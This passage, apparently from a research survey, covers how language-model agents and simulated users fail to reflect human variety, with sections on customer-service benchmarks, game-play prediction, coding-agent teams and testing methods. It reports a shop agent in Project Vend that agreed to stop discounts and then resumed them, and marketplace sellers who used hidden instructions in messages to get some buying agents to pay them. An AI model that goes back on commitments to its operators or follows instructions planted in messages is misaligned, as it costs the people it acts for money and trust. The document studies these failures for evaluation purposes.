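A model could get the average person right and still fail to represent how much people differ. In the 11–20 game, where a player earns a bonus by asking for exactly one less than the other player, 12% of Arad and Rubinstein's students asked for 19. In *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2026), GPT-4o played the game 1,000 times without further instructions and asked for 19 in 87% of runs. An agent that predicted people's choices from those runs would ask for 18 and expect about 35 shekels. Against the students, it would earn 20.4 on average, while asking for 17 would earn 23.0.

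Newer models' answers still vary too little. *BehaviorBench* (2026) measures the ratio of the standard deviation of models' answers to that of people's answers. It was 0.53 for Claude Opus 5, 0.54 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.70 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, all released in 2026. The models' average answers were closer to people's, differing by 0.26 to 0.42 human standard deviations.

A simulation whose answers have about half the real spread leaves out far more than half of the unusual people. Suppose answers follow a bell curve and the model gets the average right. About one real person in 44 is more than two standard deviations above the average. If the simulated spread is 0.70 times the real one, about one simulated person in 470 is that far above the average, and if it is 0.53 times, about one in 12,000. A designer who simulated 1,000 users with the narrower spread would probably not see anyone that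 unusual.

*CogGym* (2026) includes an example of models settling on one answer where people hesitate. Participants saw the numbers 15, 39 and 35 and judged whether 41 was likely to belong with them. All ten runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 answered yes, because all the numbers are odd. Only 18% of participants agreed, perhaps because the others were looking for numbers close to the three they had seen. There were only 11 participants, and the researchers chose the example because the disagreement was so large, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

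Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, did not fix this problem in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026). The study tested 360 combinations of temperature, model size and other settings, using Qwen 2.5 models with up to 32 billion parameters. Higher temperatures widened the spread of answers but didn't reproduce the human mix of reasoning levels. Randomness scatters one type of player's answers around its usual choice, while human answers vary because some people stop after one step of reasoning and others continue.

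The difference matters once an interaction lasts more than one move, as it did with the drivers who never yield. Teo also had the models play ten rounds of a game in which four players decide how much to pay into a shared pot. People start by giving about half of what they have, then give less as they see others holding back. Models of every size tested kept their contributions level or raised them. An agent tested against these models would therefore not encounter the decline in cooperation that occurs among people. The models are small by current standards, so the result may not hold for the largest ones.

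### Simulated customers

Lack of variety matters in practice because developers now use language models to stand in for people. In τ-bench, a common test of customer-service agents, the agent handles requests to an airline or an online shop while a second model plays the customer, following written instructions. A program then checks whether the agent made the right changes to the database.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the second model with 451 people and compared them with 31 simulated customers on the same 165 tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. Most of the general-purpose simulators produced a higher rate, and the highest was 77.8%. The conversations help to explain why:

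| Share of customer messages | People | GPT-4o as customer |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changing approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

A real customer asking for help with a return might give only a first name, while a simulated one often supplies the full name, email address and order number at once, so the agent never has to ask. Simulated customers also tend to respond to an agent's mistake by politely trying something else, whereas a real person might complain.

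Harder conversations probably don't account for the whole drop of up to 14 points. The participants were role-playing, and some may have strayed from their instructions in ways that changed the database. The automatic check is also a poor guide to whether customers were satisfied. People judged 71% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and a third of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful.

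Zhou and colleagues found that better models don't reliably simulate customers better. When four models trained specifically to imitate users or human-like behaviour played the customer, the agent succeeded less often than it did with human customers, apparently because the models struggled to follow the task. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini how real customers differ from simulated ones, some of its behaviour became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

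An average over real customers can hide large differences too. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested a GPT-4o agent on 18 shopping tasks, chosen so that its success rates with simulated customers were evenly spaced from 0% to 100% and averaged 50%. With people in the United States, the agent averaged 45.2%. Its average was 50.6% with white speakers of Standard American English, very close to the simulated result, but 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English and 33.4% with those aged 55 and over. The gap between dialects remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. With young adults in India, Kenya and Nigeria, the agent's success rates were 44% to 46%, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant.

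Even where the simulation got the average right, it was wrong about particular tasks. US participants succeeded in 31% of the tasks that had always failed with simulated customers, and in only 39% of those that had succeeded three times out of five. Some of this mismatch is due to chance, since a task with a true success rate of 20% fails five times in a row about a third of the time. Chance doesn't explain the gap between dialects, because both groups drew from the same tasks.

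The choice of simulated customer alone can change an agent's measured success rate. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 with seven different simulated customers on 375 tasks, and the agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%. In about a quarter of the successful conversations, the simulated customer had broken its instructions, most often by giving information before the agent asked for it. This barely changed the success rate, but the agent made about one fewer tool call, so it passed without doing all the work the task was meant to test. The study measured how well the simulated customers followed their instructions, not how realistic they were, so one could follow its instructions perfectly and still be more patient than any real customer.

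### Predicting play in new games

Language models can predict people better than standard theories if a designer supplies the variety the models lack. Manning and Horton did this by combining a theory of how people differ with a small amount of human data. They wrote ten short descriptions of players, most based on level-k reasoning. For example, one player varies between levels 1 and 3, and another picks low numbers at random. GPT-4o played the 11–20 game under each description, and Manning and Horton then calculated which mixture of descriptions best matched the choices of Arad and Rubinstein's 108 students. Nearly half the weight went to the player who varies between levels 1 and 3, and a third to one who varies between levels 0 and 5.

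A mixture can match one set of data for the wrong reasons, so Manning and Horton tested theirs on the two other versions of the game that Arad and Rubinstein had used. It predicted both much better than GPT-4o without instructions. For comparison, they built a second mixture from players who always pick a fixed number. It fitted the original data perfectly, since such a mixture can reproduce any set of shares, but it predicted the other two versions worse than GPT-4o without instructions. Mixtures of historical figures and of personality types did badly even on the original game.

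The main test used new games. Manning and Horton varied the range of numbers, the payoffs and the rule for the bonus to define 883,320 games, some competitive and some cooperative, and drew 1,500 at random. They recruited 4,500 people to play one game each, about three people per game, without changing the mixture. To compare the mixture with another forecast, they averaged over games the quantity

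log P(choice | mixture) − log P(choice | other forecast)

where P is the probability that a forecast gave to what a person chose. An average of 0.39 against the cognitive hierarchy model means that the mixture typically gave people's choices e^0.39, or 1.48, times as much probability:

| Other forecast | Probability ratio in favour of the mixture |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without instructions | 1.54 |
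| Cognitive hierarchy, average level 1.5 | 1.48 |
| Nash equilibrium | 1.38 |
| Every option equally likely | 1.22 |

Because the games were a random sample, the result should hold for the whole family of games, which makes it stronger evidence than success on a few hand-picked ones. But the last row shows that the theories were weak baselines here. A forecast that treated every option as equally likely beat both of them, since this measure heavily penalises forecasts that are confident and wrong. The cognitive hierarchy model also used a default average level rather than one fitted to these games. The mixture beat the equal-likelihood forecast by a modest margin.

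The mixture also predicts how a group's choices will be distributed, not what a particular person will do. People chose the option it rated most likely 24% of the time, whereas a random guess would be right less than 10% of the time. The method doesn't account for who is playing, and each person played only once, so the experiment can't show whether it would recognise somebody's habits. An agent could use the mixture as its starting belief about a stranger and then update that belief, as the language agents with Bayesian partner beliefs do.

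### Customers and sellers who take advantage

An agent that handles someone else's money can lose it by being too trusting. In 2025, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. *Project Vend* (2025) describes how customers talked the agent into giving them discounts and free goods, and the shop lost money. When an employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when nearly every customer was staff, the agent said it would stop, but it was offering discounts again within days.

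Anthropic suggested that training as a helpful assistant had made the model too willing to agree to requests. In an ordinary chat, the person asking is usually the person the model is meant to serve, but in a shop the customer's gain can be the owner's loss, so the same readiness to help becomes a wrong assumption about what the customer wants. Anthropic described a second phase in December 2025, in which newer Claude models with better tools and procedures mostly stopped losing money, though people could still talk them into bad deals. The customers were mainly employees who enjoyed testing the agent, so ordinary shoppers might have cost it less money.

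Buying agents can also be too trusting. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulated a market in which agents acting for customers dealt with agents acting for businesses. The buying agents tended to accept the first offer they received without comparing others, which rewarded sellers for responding quickly rather than for making a better offer. Some sellers also tried to manipulate the buyers, for example with invented credentials or instructions hidden in messages. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted these tactics, but GPT-4o and some smaller models sent payments to the manipulative sellers. A customer's losses therefore depend partly on which model acts for them, and a seller who can identify the model can choose tactics to suit it.

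### Coding partners

Teams of coding agents can fail in the opposite way, by giving too little weight to what a partner has told them. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of agents 652 programming tasks. Each agent had to add a different feature to its own copy of the same program, and the two could message each other. The researchers then merged the copies and ran the tests for both features. Pairs of GPT-5 agents and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents, both models from 2025, succeeded about 25% of the time. A single agent adding both features succeeded about twice as often.

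The single agent had an advantage because it could see both features and all of its own changes. The comparison shows how much performance drops when the work is divided this way. No human pairs attempted the same tasks. In a smaller test on 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 69% with two agents to 30% with four.

Agents spent up to a fifth of their steps messaging each other, which reduced clashing edits but did not significantly raise the success rate. Agents could agree on who would edit which lines and still choose incompatible values for the same setting.

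Khatua and colleagues read through 50 failures and attributed 42% to wrong expectations of the partner, 32% to broken commitments and 26% to poor communication. In one case of wrong expectations, an agent explained exactly where it would insert a piece of code, and its partner went ahead as if that code would not exist. With only 50 cases, the 42% could easily be off by more than ten points, and telling a wrong expectation from a broken commitment is a matter of judgement. Even so, the results suggest that many failures had little to do with programming skill.

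This differs from using an average model for an unusual partner, because the agent had the information it needed and didn't use it. Both agents ran on the same language model, and the partner had often announced its plan. The cooking agents failed in a similar way when they guessed their partner's job correctly and still chose a job that didn't fit.

Khatua and colleagues suspect that training plays a part. A model learns not to accept claims it can't check, which is sensible with a user who may be misleading it. But an agent can't see its partner's copy of the program, so it has to rely on what the partner reports. More trust would have helped these agents, though it would have harmed the shopkeeper. In the successful runs, the agents reduced the need for trust by naming the exact lines each would edit, or by offering two complete plans and having the partner pick one. The rate of clashing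 edits was 29% when an agent sent a plan in its first message and 52% when it didn't.

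## Testing an agent with unusual actors

Many of the failures on roads and in language-model agents involved particular people, vehicles or situations, so a test that produces only an average score can easily miss them. Suppose agent A scores 100 with 95% of partners and 0 with the rest, while agent B scores 90 with everyone:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 95 | 90 |
| Average of the worst 5% of cases | 0 | 90 |
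| Score with ordinary partners | 100 | 90 |
| Score with unusual partners | 0 | 90 |

A has the better mean. The mean should be the deciding measure when one owner takes all the gains and losses, no single loss is serious, and the test partners appear in realistic proportions. The average over the worst 5% of cases should be the deciding measure when a good result with one person can't make up for a bad result with another, for example when the bad result is an injury. This average is also useful when the tester doesn't know what the failing partners have in common, but it depends on the cut-off (over the worst 10% of cases, A averages 50).

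Testers should choose between agents by their results for each type of partner when a requirement has to hold for every group, or when the mix of partners may change. If unusual partners made up more than 10% of the total, B would have the higher mean. A tester can work out which agent has the higher mean for any mix from the results by type, but not from the figure of 95 alone.

Language models show similar differences. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Perfect Teammates*, gave 13 models 1,000 tasks in which an agent collects facts from several simulated colleagues. They then repeated each task with one colleague who answered about the wrong context (such as April instead of March), left out a detail or missed the first request. The agent could still get the right facts by following up. The table shows how often four of the models solved the task:

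| Model | Reliable colleagues | Wrong context | Missing detail | Missed request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.7% | 90.7% | 95.7% | 95.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.7% | 45.8% | 77.0% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99.3% | 74.1% | 88.5% | 99.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 92.6% | 14.5% | 73.8% | 89.3% |

If 5% of tasks involved a colleague who answered about the wrong context and all other colleagues were reliable, Claude Opus 5 would average 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 96.1%. But with that kind of colleague, GPT-5.6 Sol fails about six times as often as Claude Opus 5.

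### Listing the types and holding some out

Tests with simulated partners are cheap and repeatable, so they can come before tests with people. The designer needs a list of the types of actor the agent may meet, and can draw it from logs, accident reports and people who know the work. For customer-service agents, *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) suggests four kinds of difficult customer: those who ask for services that don't exist, go off topic, lose patience or send unfinished messages.

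A long list of test partners may still test only a few skills, because two partners who behave differently but call for the same response are nearly the same test. *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) generated up to 194 *Overcooked* partners with different preferences, trained a best response to each, and selected up to 30 partners whose best responses differed most.

Wang and colleagues also divide the agent's score by the best response's score with the same partner. If an agent scores 20 with a beginner and the best response scores 25, the agent gets 0.8. If it scores 60 with an expert and the best response scores 200, it gets 0.3. By this measure, existing agents did worse with expert partners than with moderately skilled ones, so the list should include experts as well as beginners. But their summary score averages only the middle half of the results. Agent A would get full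 marks because its failures all fall in the lowest quarter, which the summary leaves out.

The tester should keep whole types of partner out of training, because new members of a familiar type can be an easy test. In the landing game that Simmons and colleagues used, the fictitious co-play agent scored 280 with new partners of the type it had trained with and 233 with three other types. The agent from a jointly trained population scored 278 and 243. The agent trained with human-like partners scored higher with the other types (267) than with new partners of its own type (203), but human-like partners were the hardest type for every agent.

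A tester can hold out one type of actor at a time and train a fresh agent on the rest. This estimates how well agents trained this way handle types nobody thought of. If the designer then trains the final agent on every type, that agent needs its own test with actors not used in its training.

### Unit tests

Software engineers use unit tests to check that a program gives the right output in a particular case. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (Knott, Carroll and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea to agents that play *Overcooked*. Each test puts the agent in a situation where the right behaviour is obvious to a person, and checks whether the agent does it within a time limit.

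Some tests concern the state of the kitchen. For example, if a finished soup is standing on a counter, the agent should deliver it whoever its partner is. Others concern the partner, who might insist on delivering a soup while the agent is blocking the way. The rest are meant to require memory. For example, if the partner has stopped moving, perhaps because they have left the keyboard, the agent should take over their jobs.

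Knott and colleagues varied the starting positions and ran each test 50 times. None of the agents trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65%. A hand-designed planner passed 86% of the kitchen tests, 95% of the partner tests and 75% of the memory tests, so high scores were possible. But the planner has almost no memory, so many of the memory tests evidently don't require much memory.

They also measured each agent's average score with 20 simulated partners. In three of the four changes to training that they highlight, the average score and the unit tests gave different answers:

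- Starting practice games from situations in recorded human games generally raised pass rates, but left the average score the same or lowered it.
- Training with one planner instead of one clone improved results on the kitchen tests with almost no change in the average score.
- Training with a mixture of clones and planners raised the average score, but pass rates stayed about the same as with clones alone.

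Only the change from a single training partner to a population moved both measures in the same direction. The two human models also had similar average scores but very different pass rates:

| Human model | Average score | Kitchen tests | Partner tests | Memory tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone of human play | 71.8 | 21% | 45% | 29% |
| Planner fitted to human play | 77.7 | 81% | 74% | 53% |

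Unit tests cover only the cases their designers think of. Knott and colleagues also left out situations with several reasonable responses. They found further cases by watching the trained agents and playing with them in unusual ways. An agent that passes every test may still fail with a partner the designers didn't anticipate.

### Cross-play and proxy humans

*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) tests agents with copies of themselves, other trained agents, a proxy human and people. In cross-play, researchers usually pair agents trained by the same method from different random starting points, as *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) does. If agents score much higher with their training partners than in cross-play, they are probably relying on private conventions.

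Agents from one program may be more alike than agents from different teams' programs. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* by varying the technical details of one training method in the cooperative game Yokai. They kept the 11 versions that played well enough and trained eight agents with each. Pairs from the same version scored 4.89 on average and pairs from different versions scored 4.85, a difference well within the margin of error. This supports the usual shortcut of testing agents with partners from the same program, but the study covered only one method and one game, and no humans played.

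Wolski and colleagues also found that cross-play scores tend to form separate clusters, so a test with only a few agents can mislead. In one version, three of the eight agents were noticeably weak. Eight agents form 28 pairs, 18 of which include at least one weak agent, so the effective sample size is closer to eight than to 28.

Cross-play is useful for choosing between agents only if it ranks them as people would. Wang and colleagues compared the rankings of five agents in two kitchens, using games with 145 people as the standard. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and −1 means the reverse order. The self-play agent came last in every ranking, which makes the tests look more accurate than they are, so the table also gives the correlation among the other four:

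| Test partners | Ring kitchen, all five | Ring kitchen, without self-play | Circuit kitchen, all five | Circuit kitchen, without self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' varied partners | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Proxy human | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.80 |

In the circuit kitchen, scores with the self-play partners put the four better agents in almost the reverse of their order with people. The agent trained with hidden preferences came fourth, although it did best with people. These are only two kitchens and a handful of agents, so the exact correlations are unreliable. Testing with the varied partners may also favour the agent trained with hidden preferences, because Wang and colleagues made those partners in much the same way as the agent's training partners. Still, the results are a good reason not to choose an agent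 by cross-play alone. Simmons and colleagues note that researchers rarely test how well cross-play predicts results with people, and they designed their planned study to test this.

A proxy human has a different weakness, because it and the training partner both average over the same population. This is true even when the two are clones of separate random halves of the recordings, as in Carroll and colleagues' experiment.

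Suppose 10% of players always pass on the left and the rest always pass on the right. Each clone then passes on the left about 10% of the time. If a clone chooses independently at each encounter, it passes on the left five times in a row in only about one in 100,000 games, but one in ten real players does so in every game. The agent can therefore score well with the second clone without ever having coped with a player who always passes on the left.

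Splitting the recordings by person or group makes the test harder. Kang and colleagues did this with two groups of students. Knott and colleagues instead split theirs into halves with similar average scores, which made the halves more alike. They also think their mixture of clones and planners raised the average score mainly because the test partners were a similar mixture.

A measure of how realistic a proxy is can also overlook differences between individuals. Zhou and colleagues scored simulated customers on their similarity to people. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, compared with 92.7 when they scored people against one another. The behavioural part of the score compares overall rates. If 15% of real customers' messages are polite, a simulator that makes every customer polite in 15% of messages gets full marks for politeness, even if some real customers are always polite and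 most never are.

### Searching for partners that cause failures

A program can search for partners that an agent handles badly, but it must leave out saboteurs with whom no agent could score. Wang and colleagues give every simulated partner some reward for the team's score, and drop any partner that can't deliver a soup even when paired with the agent that plays best with it.

The search should also include tasks that combine difficulties. Huang and colleagues tested tasks in which one colleague answered about the wrong context, another left out a value and a third missed the first request. If these problems affected GPT-5.6 Sol independently, its results with each problem alone would predict a success rate of about 35% on the combined tasks, but the actual rate was 19.6%. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the same calculation gives 66%, but the actual rate was 45.2%.

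A language-model agent's results also depend on which model plays its partner. *PAC-BENCH* (2026) tested pairs of agents that had to complete a task without revealing private information. GPT-5.1 did consistently well with different partner models, while other models' results varied more. Adversarial partners lowered success in every setting.

### Testing with people

A random sample of n people includes at least one member of a type with share s with probability

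1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

For this to reach 95%, the tester needs:

| Share of the type | People needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Carroll and colleagues tested each agent with about 20 people, so a type that makes up 1% of the population had only an 18% chance of appearing with any one agent. Testing with one member of the type can also miss a failure that occurs with only some members. If an agent fails with one in ten members of a 1% type, a random sample would need 2,995 people for a 95% chance of showing at least one failure, but a sample drawn only from that type would need 29.

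Testers should therefore recruit people for their differences. Wang and colleagues' 145 participants all came through one university's internal platform and were aged 18 to 35, so the study says little about older or less practised users. Seshadri and colleagues instead recruited people in the United States by dialect and age. Their customer-service agent's success rates were:

| Age | Speakers of Standard American English | Speakers of African American Vernacular English |
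|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% |

The gap between dialects grew with age, from 8 to 19 points. Success didn't fall with age among speakers of Standard American English, so a test of older users in that group alone would have missed the problem. The lowest figure comes from 22 people with four tasks each, which gives a margin of error of at least ten points.

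When testers recruit this way, they should weight each group's result by its real share of the population when calculating the overall mean. They should also record more than the score. *CollabBench* (2026), which uses simulated players with different personalities, criticises tests that measure only efficiency and leave out the social side of working together.

For rare and dangerous failures, even a long record leaves wide uncertainty. Cruise reported one collision of the relevant kind in 123,560 driverless left turns. If x is the expected number of such events in that many turns, the chance of seeing no more than one is

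e⁻ˣ(1 + x)

This falls to 5% when x is 4.74, so the true rate could be as high as 4.74 in 123,560, or about 1 in 26,000, at a one-sided confidence level of 95%.

That bound assumes the turns are independent and applies only to the mix of drivers the cars had met. In a city where twice as many drivers go straight from a turning lane, the failure rate could double. New software also needs a new test record. To show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 turns, a company would need about 300,000 turns without a failure.

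### Signs in the logs

Once the agent is in use, an operator can detect a failing average model by sorting the agent's logs by actor. One sign of failure is an actor whose actions repeatedly have high surprise, defined as −log₂ P, where P is the probability the model gave the action. If the model gives yielding a probability of 97%, a driver who yields has a surprise of 0.04 bits and one who refuses has 5.1 bits. The average over all drivers can stay at the expected 0.19 bits even if a few drivers refuse every time. If refusals were independent, only one driver in 37,000 would refuse three times in a row, so 20 such drivers in a log of 10,000 drivers would be strong evidence of a separate type.

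Deadlock is another sign. The agent and its partner may wait for each other, repeat the same movements or keep asking each other the same question. Deadlock may not show in the final score. When a colleague missed a request, GPT-5.6 Sol still solved 97.4% of Huang and colleagues' tasks, but waiting added an average of 1.46 rounds to each task.

Failures may also be concentrated in a few actors. Suppose 1,000 customers make ten requests each and the agent fails on 2% of requests, which is 200 failures. If the failures were spread randomly across customers, about one customer would have three or more. If 20 customers have five each, they account for half of all failures, and the operator should find out what those customers have in common. It may be their behaviour or a kind of request that would cause trouble whoever made it.

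An agent that doesn't notice a problem may leave none of these signs. When a colleague answered about the wrong context, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash didn't try to correct the answer in 87% of tasks and usually finished quickly with a wrong result. Operators therefore need to check a sample of cases that look normal against the facts. They should also look at who stops using the agent, since a customer who leaves after one bad experience adds only one failure to the log.
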